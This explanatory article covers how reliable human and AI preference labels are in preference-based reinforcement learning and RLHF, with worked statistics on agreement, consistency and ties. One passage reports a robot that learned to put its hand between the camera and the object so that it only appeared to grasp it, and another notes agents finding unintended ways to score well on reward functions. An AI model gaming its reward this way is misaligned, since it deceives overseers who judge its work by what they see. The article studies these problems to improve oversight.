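# How reliable are preference labels in reinforcement learning? Agreement, consistency and short comparisons

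## Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains software agents from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. A program uses the judgements to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and then trains the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used the method to train simulated robots to walk and do backflips, and agents to play Atari games. Developers use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape chatbots' answers. Because the judgements replace a written goal, mistakes in them can become mistakes in the agent's behaviour.

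In reinforcement learning generally, an agent observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

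In a game that already has a score, the score can serve as the reward. For most other tasks, somebody has to write the reward function, and an agent may find unintended ways to score well on it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two attempts to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In one, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the robot learned a working but inelegant flip. In the other, a person spent less than an hour comparing about 900 pairs of clips, choosing the clip in each pair that came closer to a backflip, and the robot learned a better one.

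### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out the standard version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most later work follows it closely and adds ways to ask fewer questions or train the policy better.

The loop begins with the agent acting under a random policy, so its early behaviour is mostly aimless. The program stores all of this behaviour and draws segments from it, which are short stretches of observations and actions that a person sees as video clips of one to two seconds. Some earlier systems had asked people to compare whole runs. With clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Two clips of an agent twitching still give a viewer little to judge, so PEBBLE, a later algorithm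 described in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), trains the agent to seek out varied situations before anyone compares clips.

Next the program picks pairs of segments to ask about. A thousand segments make 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to label. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, usually three. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

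A labeller, which can be a person, a formula or an AI model, then compares the two segments. The labeller's recorded answer is called a preference label. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took an average of three to five seconds per pair.

The program uses the new labels to refit the reward model, a neural network that turns each observation-action pair into a number, so that preferred segments receive higher totals. The policy trains on those numbers as if they came from the environment. As the policy improves, it produces behaviour that no label has covered yet, so the program cuts new segments and collects labels for them.

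Collecting labels throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same rally over and over. The backflip agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience but received only 900 labels, so a single label influences a good deal of behaviour that nobody looked at.

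### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To fit the reward model, the program needs some link between rewards, which nobody observes, and answers, which only name a winner. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards inside the first segment (its partial return) and R₂ the same sum for the second. The model puts the chance that the labeller prefers the first segment at

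P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the summed rewards are 3 and 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and the chance of preferring the first segment is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference. The Elo system in chess likewise uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

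The program then compares these predictions with the labels by means of the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison the loss is

−[μ₁ ln P(first) + μ₂ ln P(second)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the labeller chose the first segment, and 0 and 1 if they chose the second. In the example, a choice of the first segment costs −ln 0.73 = 0.31 and a choice of the second costs −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training changes the network to bring down the total over all labels. An answer that the model did not expect pulls harder than one it did, here with a force of 0.73 on the reward gap against 0.27. A wrong label on an easy pair can therefore do more damage than a wrong label on a close one.

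The model assumes that a labeller adds up the reward inside each segment and errs more often when the totals are close. Some evidence supports the second assumption. In the human tests of *CLARIFY* (2025), labels became clearer and more accurate as the gap in true return between two robot segments grew. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that people called about 60% of very similar pairs indistinguishable, but were right more than 80% of the time when they did choose.

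The formula may not fit well when the difference in reward is large. At a difference of 10, it predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000, but people press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This assumption lowers a predicted probability of 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. A wrong answer on a pair with a difference of 10 then adds 3 units of loss instead of 10.

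Giving each segment a single number also rules out circular preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects that human preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular when the matter is complex. On this view, the scalar reward is a convenient assumption that makes the optimization possible and should not be treated as a finding about people.

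### Ties and pairs that nobody can compare

Christiano and colleagues also let their contractors answer "tie" or "can't tell". They recorded a tie as an even split, with μ₁ and μ₂ both 0.5, which pulls the two predicted totals together, and left "can't tell" out of the data. Lee and colleagues use the same scheme and write the labels as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, give equal and incomparable pairs the same label, −1, and train on neither, so they discard the ties that Christiano and colleagues would keep. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses −1 only for indifference.

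Some datasets have no ties because labellers could not choose one. Lambert notes that Anthropic collected preferences for early Claude models on an eight-point scale with no midpoint. The public chatbot leaderboard Arena, by contrast, lets users choose a tie.

The way ties are handled affects the learned rewards. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no tie outcome, but extensions of it do. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses one to work out what happens when labellers who see no difference have to pick a winner anyway. If two equally good items tie a third of the time, forced choices lead the plain model to learn a reward gap of 0.90 for a pair whose true gap is 1. Counting each tie as half a win for each item has the same effect on average, because its loss equals the mean loss of the two possible coin-flip answers. Dropping the ties gives a gap of 1.31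 under the same assumptions.

It is less certain how well the tie model describes people. The ties in Liu and colleagues' training experiment came from language models, because few human datasets record any. A tie also doesn't always mean equal quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of chatbot comparisons in which 30–40% were draws, and found that rating systems predicted results 1–3% better when they ignored the draws.

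### People, formulas and AI models as labellers

The method exists because human labellers can recognize behaviour that they could not specify. Christiano and colleagues used contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The contractors read one or two sentences about each task, played each Atari game for five minutes, and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs.

An oracle labeller adds up the true reward in each segment and always prefers the segment with the higher sum. This works only where the true reward is already known, as in a game with a score. Such tasks don't need preference learning, but the oracle answers instantly, and researchers can check the trained policy against the true reward. They can also add errors to the labels on purpose, creating what are known as simulated teachers. In Atari games with rare rewards, both segments often contain zero reward,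 so the oracle returns a tie.

AI models are the newest labellers. Wang and colleagues gave a vision-language model, which takes images and text, two images of a robot's attempts and a written goal, such as opening a drawer. The model wrote a comparison of the images, then produced the label in a second query. Each "segment" was one still image, so the model judged positions without seeing movement. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five such images at once. They reasoned that a person gets tired and struggles to rank many similar outcomes, while a model can do it in one query, and that a ranking of five images gives ten pairwise comparisons.

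### Four meanings of "reliable"

Calling preference labels reliable can mean that different labellers give the same answers, that one labeller gives the same answers on another occasion, that the labels match a known standard, or that they express what the person who set the task wants. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, concerns people who classify texts and calls the first three replicability, stability and accuracy. Accuracy is the strongest evidence of the three, but trusted standards are rare, so most fields rely on agreement, measured either as a raw percentage or as kappa, which corrects for chance. Simulated robots and games are unusual in having a standard for every label.

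An invented example shows how the four can differ. In clip A, a two-legged robot lunges two metres to the right and is falling forward when the clip ends. In clip B, it takes steady steps, covers a metre and a half and stays upright. The programmed reward increases with distance, so the oracle ranks A higher. The person who set the task wants a robot that can keep walking, and would choose B. Two labellers, Ana and Ben, see the pair on Monday and again on Friday.

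| Answers | Do Ana and Ben agree? | Does each repeat the same answer? | Do the labels match the programmed reward? | Do they express what the person wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A on both days | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both choose B on both days | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana always chooses A, Ben always B | No | Yes | Ana's only | Ben's only |
| Both choose A on Monday, B on Friday | Yes, on each day | No | Monday's only | Friday's only |

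Each of these patterns is plausible. Under the instructions that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their Walker robot, labellers judge clips by movement to the right, use height only to break ties, and consider only what happens within the clip. Careful labellers following these instructions would choose A every time. Ana and Ben would consistently disagree if Ana cared about speed and Ben about balance. If both tend to favour the clip on the left, and the clips swap sides between Monday and Friday, they will agree with each other on both days but reverse their choice on Friday.

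Such patterns may not reveal the cause of a problem. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that low agreement between stable labellers points to real differences of opinion, and low agreement between unstable ones to an ambiguous task or careless work. In the paper's own small experiment, 16 people labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart, and the patterns had no clear relation to expert readers' judgments of the causes.

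When a label disagrees with the reward function used to check it, the labeller is not necessarily at fault. The usual reward functions for simulated robots subtract points for large joint torques, which a viewer cannot see on video. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their tasks. If they had kept it, even attentive labellers would have given answers that counted as wrong.

Whether labels express what somebody wants is the hardest of the four to test, because repeating the question may not help. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give stable answers about a quality the researchers did not intend to measure. Sometimes a person may have no preference to record. In one dataset they examined, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out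 of 100 on three occasions.

Labellers can also know what they want but be unable to tell whether the agent is doing it. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Labellers watching the video could have agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, while rewarding this behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that labellers could judge depth.

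## Agreement between different labellers

Researchers measure agreement by showing the same pair to several people and counting how often their answers match. Most published figures are for chatbot replies and text summaries, because language model developers have collected so many labels. The calculation is the same for clips of a robot.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two labellers give the same answer. With three or more labellers, it is averaged over all pairs, so a 2–1 vote counts as one match out of three. Raw agreement is easy to understand but can overstate reliability, since two people answering at random will agree on half of all two-way questions on average.

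Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For two labellers,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if both people kept their usual rates of choosing A and B but ignored the clips. Suppose Ana and Ben label 20 pairs:

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses A | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Ana chooses B | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

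Ana and Ben agree on 14 of 20 pairs, or 70%. Ana chose A 65% of the time and Ben 55%, so by chance they would both choose A on 0.65 × 0.55 = 35.75% of pairs and both choose B on 0.35 × 0.45 = 15.75%. Expected chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.515, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.38, which means their agreement is 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of labellers. The formula is the same, but pₑ comes from all the labellers' answers pooled. Here 24 of the 40 answers are A, so pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and kappa is 0.375.

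Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Ana and Ben disagree on 30% of pairs, while two answers drawn at random from their 40 would differ 49.2% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.492 = 0.39. The gap between alpha and Fleiss' kappa shrinks as the number of answers grows. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, the two statistics differed by at most 0.003 on each of three questions. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, alpha can handle missing answers and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, "much better" against "slightly better" is a smaller disagreement than "A is better" against "B is better". Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also account for this.

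Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though Landis and Koch described these divisions as arbitrary. The same raw agreement can also produce very different kappas. If both labellers choose A on 90% of pairs, chance agreement is 82%, so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

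### Scoring a single pair

These statistics describe a whole batch of comparisons. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, also wanted to know how strongly people agreed on each pair. They had 50 people judge every pair of clips of a simulated walking robot, and measured how far the votes lay from an even split. If a share p of the voters chooses A and a share q chooses B, the score is

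(√2 · √(p² + q²) − 1) / (√2 − 1).

An even split scores 0 and a unanimous vote scores 1. The formula printed in the paper multiplies by √2 − 1 instead of dividing by it. This must be a mistake, because a unanimous vote would then score only 0.17 instead of the 1 stated in the text.

The score rises slowly near an even split. A 30–20 vote scores 0.05, a 40–10 vote 0.40 and a 45–5 vote 0.68. Metcalf and colleagues call a score below 0.4 a weak preference, so even a 39–11 vote counts as weak.

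### How a majority can be right when individuals disagree

Low agreement doesn't always mean that the labels are poor. Suppose one clip in every pair is better, each person independently picks it 75% of the time, and the better clip is A in half of the pairs. Two people agree when both are right (56.25% of the time) or both are wrong (6.25%), for a total of 62.5%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is only 0.25. Yet a majority of three people picks the better clip 84% of the time, a majority of five picks it 90% of the time, and a majority of 50 fails to pick it in only about one in 8,000 pairs.

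Taking a majority vote helps only if people are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. If each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Shared mistakes are harder to notice. If everyone judges the same three-quarters of the pairs correctly and makes the same mistake on the rest, kappa is 1, but a majority of 50 people is still right only 75% of the time, no better than one person. Labellers could have made this kind of shared mistake with the robot hand that only appeared to be holding an object.

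In one well-documented case, voting helped about as much as the simple model predicts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. Because the researchers made mistakes too, this small gain in agreement can reflect a larger gain in accuracy. If everyone is equally accurate and errs independently, as the model assumes, 72% agreement implies that each person is right 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time but would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time.

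For the same reason, a model can predict people's answers more often than those people agree with each other. A model that always chose the more popular option would match a randomly chosen person at least as often as two people match each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels, but under the assumptions above, a model that always chose the more popular option would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

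Voting also has drawbacks. The labour spent on three votes for one pair could have gone to three different pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one vote per pair. If labellers can call a tie, three votes may not produce a winner. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used three people's grades to decide which of two search systems had done better, and 22 of 311 comparisons produced no winner.

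A majority label also hides how close the vote was, so 26–24 looks the same as 50–0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that reward models trained on majority labels favoured one chatbot reply over the other about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote made the models less decisive overall, but their predictions still did not show which pairs people had disagreed on.

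### Published agreement rates

Later papers often compare their agreement rates with three from 2020 to 2022. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and gave each some questions from a shared pool. These labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73%.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the labelling for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors, partly for their agreement with its researchers. These contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Members of a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

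In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and checked their writing rather than their preference labels. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. This figure does not measure how often the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

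Two later projects reused Anthropic's data. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), graduate students compared 720 pairs of replies, with instructions that deliberately left "quality" undefined. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the replies before choosing, and these people's choices matched the original labels 59% of the time.

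Other recent studies used experts. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals compare work from their own occupations, such as documents and slides. Assessing a task took them 109 minutes on average. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* used 16 experts to compare long research reports. Neither group of experts agreed with each other more often than the 2020 contractors did.

| Study | Year | Labellers | What they compared | Agreement |
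|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Screened, paid labellers | Summaries, ties excluded | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | About 40 screened contractors | Chatbot replies, ranked four to nine at a time | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Crowdworkers against researchers | Chatbot replies | 63% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | 33 students, two per pair | 720 pairs of chatbot replies, "no preference" counted as an answer | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
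| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | 2025 | People whose reading the study tracked | Chatbot replies | Alpha 0.25 |
| *GDPval* | 2025 | Experts in each occupation | Professional work | 71% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 2026 | 16 experts, three per pair | 5,651 pairs of research reports | 71%, Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |

People can agree far more often when a question has a factual answer. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, raters who checked whether a piece of work contained the right numbers, fields and formatting gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time. Chance agreement was 57.6%, so the raters did not agree just because most of the work passed.

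### Why the rates are hard to compare

Agreement rates differ between studies partly because labellers had different numbers of options. In Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labellers chose the best of four texts and agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Chance agreement was 25%, not the 50% expected with two options, so these figures are not directly comparable with 72%. Corrected for chance, they give kappas of about 0.17 and 0.28. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the researchers in that project agreed with one another about 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.47. On a two-way question, the same kappa would mean 73% agreement, the same as among the researchers of 2020.

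The treatment of ties can matter even more. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students agreed on 59% of pairs when "no preference" counted as a separate answer, and on 81% when it counted as compatible with any answer. Stiennon and colleagues dropped every comparison on which either person was indifferent. The students gave no preference in 20% of their answers, which implies that they would agree on about 72% of pairs under this rule. Depending on the rule, the students' labels can therefore look much worse than Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 labels, much better, or about the same.

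Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. In *HREF* (2024), which collected four judgements per pair of chatbot replies, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. A dataset with more of the high-agreement tasks would have a higher average even if its labellers were no more careful.

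Even two kappas may not be comparable if the labels were collected differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has 12,000. MultiPref's labellers compared two replies directly and could call a tie. HelpSteer2's labellers scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out the preference from the difference between the scores.

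Pooling several questions into one calculation can also raise kappa. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 across all its rating questions, which it notes is higher than the average for the separate questions. Some questions tend to get higher ratings than others, and labellers can agree on that without agreeing on which answers are best.

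### What disagreement means

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show a pair of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data on which 22 labellers split 11–11. The labellers may have been guessing, or each half may have firmly preferred a different summary, and the vote alone cannot distinguish these cases. They call for different responses, because more votes can correct random mistakes but cannot settle a conflict over what people want.

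Standard reward models treat disagreement between labellers as error. The best evidence for this view comes from Stiennon and colleagues' study, in which researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with one another. This suggests that they had often disagreed because someone had missed something that a colleague could point out. But people may also agree after a discussion because they defer to the most confident person in the room, so the figure probably overstates how much of the disagreement was error.

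Gooding and Mansoor attribute disagreement more to how close the two items are in quality. Both summaries in the 11–11 pair ask whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip, and they differ mainly in wording. In another pair, about a relationship with a married man, all 22 labellers chose the clearer summary. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers also agreed least when both summaries came from the same model. In Metcalf and colleagues' robot study, Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 as the early, mostly random movements gave way to recognizable behaviour. But closeness doesn't seem to explain all disagreement, because people judging items of similar quality should have only slight preferences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in HelpSteer2.

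Labellers can disagree strongly when a question is ambiguous, because they may interpret it differently. If one chatbot reply is more helpful but less safe than another, a labeller asked to pick the better one must decide which quality matters more. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall judgement agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Disagreement on each quality was less than a fifth lower than on the overall judgement.

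The form of the question can also change which items people dispute. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students rated each reply separately and also compared replies in pairs. Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but the most disputed items were mostly different, and the correlation between an item's disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. That may be too strong, because with only two people per item, a large disagreement could easily be due to chance and so would not repeat in the other format.

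Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between labellers reflects individual taste. They read samples of disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts were a factor in about a fifth of both. Errors in the replies were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. These shares are uncertain because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately on them (kappa of about 0.6). They also excluded pairs on which every labeller had only a slight preference, so close calls were less likely to appear in the samples.

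A preference for short answers reflects taste more than values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested values directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, people chose among four replies, including two selected to express opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but in every country a substantial number leaned towards each side. Some of this spread would appear even if people chose at random, because each person made only 20 choices.

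The study shows that people can disagree about values when the replies reflect different values, but ordinary replies seldom do. When the researchers sampled sets of four replies from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that reflected traditional values. Conflicts over values therefore probably account for a small part of the disagreement in ordinary chatbot data.

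To separate stable differences from mistakes, researchers need to follow the same people across many pairs. Ana and Ben's earlier answers should help predict their next disagreement if they differ in taste, but not if they are guessing. Researchers can also ask each of them the same question twice. Ouyang and colleagues ran a version of the first test by dividing their labellers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that the groups had similar preferences, although a company that selects its labellers for agreement is unlikely to find large differences among them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released a dataset that allows a broader test, with many conversations per person and more than 2,500 sets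 of replies, each judged by at least ten people.

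## Whether one labeller gives consistent answers

Researchers can look for guessing by checking whether each labeller's answers are consistent with each other. This check requires neither a second labeller nor a known correct answer.

### Four tests

The simplest test, called test-retest, is to show a labeller the same pair again later and count how often the choice stays the same. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items in between. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch only very unreliable labellers. Someone who guesses will match at least 14 of 20 earlier answers about 6% of the time, so a score of 70% is only weak evidence that a labeller isn't guessing.

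The order test repeats the pair with the two clips swapped. It catches a habit of favouring one side, which ordinary repeats miss.

For the wording test, researchers ask a labeller the same question in different words. Wording alone can change people's choices, as when the same treatment is described by its 90% survival rate or its 10% mortality rate. It is hard to change the words without changing the question. For example, "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second requirement to "Is this response accurate?", so it is a different question.

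The last test, transitivity, needs three items. A labeller who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Researchers also run all four tests on AI models, but the results below come from people.

### A cycle that no reward can reproduce

Suppose Ana judges walking robots on speed, balance and smoothness, and always picks the clip that is better on two of the three.

| | Speed | Balance | Smoothness |
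|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Clip B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Clip C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Ana prefers clip A to clip B because A is faster and better balanced. She prefers B to C because B is faster and smoother, and C to A because C is better balanced and smoother. Her rule, to choose the clip that is better on two of the three qualities, is reasonable. She would give the same answers next week or with the clips swapped, so she would pass the first two tests perfectly, but she would fail the fourth because her preferences form a cycle.

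No single reward per clip can match these choices. The first two choices require A's reward to be higher than B's and B's to be higher than C's, so A's must be higher than C's. The third choice requires the opposite. Asking Ana many more times would not help. The Bradley-Terry model fits her answers best by giving all three clips the same reward, which predicts a 50% chance for every choice. Cycles can also arise when clips are too short to show everything the labeller cares about, but Ana's clips show all of it.

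### Which failures the Bradley-Terry model predicts

The model treats each answer as a random draw, so it predicts that a labeller will sometimes answer the same comparison differently. If a labeller prefers the first clip with probability p, the chance of the same choice on two occasions is p² + (1 − p)². For a reward gap of 1, p is 73% and the labeller repeats the choice only 61% of the time. For a gap of 3, the labeller repeats it 91% of the time. Frequent changes are therefore evidence against the model only when the reward gap is large.

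The model also predicts occasional cycles. If three clips have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, a labeller who compares each pair once will produce a cycle 13% of the time. With equal rewards, this rises to 25%. One cycle is therefore weak evidence against the model. Researchers can distinguish these accidental cycles from Ana's by repeating all three comparisons several times, because accidental cycles run in either direction equally often and Ana's always runs the same way.

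Position effects are different because the plain model has no term for them. Suppose clip A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, but being on the left sways the labeller as much as 1 extra unit of reward. The labeller will choose A 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. If the program randomizes the sides, A wins 69% of the time overall and the model learns a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. If A is always on the right, the model learns no gap. Researchers can correct for position by adding a term to the formula. Wording is harder to correct for because they may not know which words matter.

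Labellers can also change their standards as they learn about the task. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who had compared videos of a robot arm. One said they had first thought the arm must not knock over a can, but gave collisions a different priority after seeing that the arm could push a can over and still pick it up. Answers from before and after such a change imply different reward functions, and a model with one fixed reward function can only compromise between them.

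### Asking the same person again

Preference datasets rarely include repeated comparisons. One recent exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered facts about them. The 87 participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one reply used stored information about them and the other did not. They rated each pair on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle.

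Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been slight. Lack of expertise probably does not explain the changes, since people were choosing which answer they would rather receive.

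This test is very small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the uncertainty is larger because only ten people gave the answers. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the direction the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in six. Some of the 24 changed answers may also have been changes to "about the same", which are less serious than reversals.

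The study nevertheless relied on the difference and tested its reward model only on strong preferences. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. But a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate, just as it can exceed an agreement rate. If people pick their usual favourite with the same probability each time, and ties are ignored, a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 85% of the time.

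Little data exists on whether people give the same answer when they judge the same robot or game clips twice. The best evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who had 42 people compare 105 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm moved cans into bins. Each person judged ten of the pairs twice during the session. The 21 people who saw only the two videos gave the same answer 79% of the time. The other 21 also had charts of unusual features and buttons that replayed key moments, such as collisions. They gave the same answer 89% of the time and took about 40% longer.

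Some of the inconsistency in the first group probably came from overlooked details. The viewing aids may not account for the whole difference between the groups, because the second group also saw the pairs in a different order and received messages suggesting a break when their answers were inconsistent. Both rates might have been lower after several days. The videos showed whole attempts at the task, so the results may not apply to segments of one or two seconds. Participants did not seem to notice their own inconsistency, since the two groups reported similar confidence in their labels.

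Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) also repeated some questions in *RobotEQ 3.0*, but the task was different. Ten people looked at still images and chose among five written actions that a robot could take. They answered 20 of the 1,800 questions twice, and the researchers gave more weight to those whose answers changed less.

### Different ratings for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency on a larger scale, using ratings from two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline.

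To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so they set a lower similarity threshold for it. They called a person inconsistent on a pair if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset.

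| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Chatbot replies | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median person's inconsistency rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is typical of labellers and not confined to a few careless people. The data support a weaker conclusion, because many of the pairs were not true repeats.

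In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. People may have had good reasons to rate the two replies differently in the other 71 pairs. The median of 56.4% is also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. It probably comes from a larger set of 43,933 pairs described in the paper's appendix, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. That set has about 30 pairs per person, but people sent only 18 messages each on average, so most of its pairs are probably different replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to tell apart.

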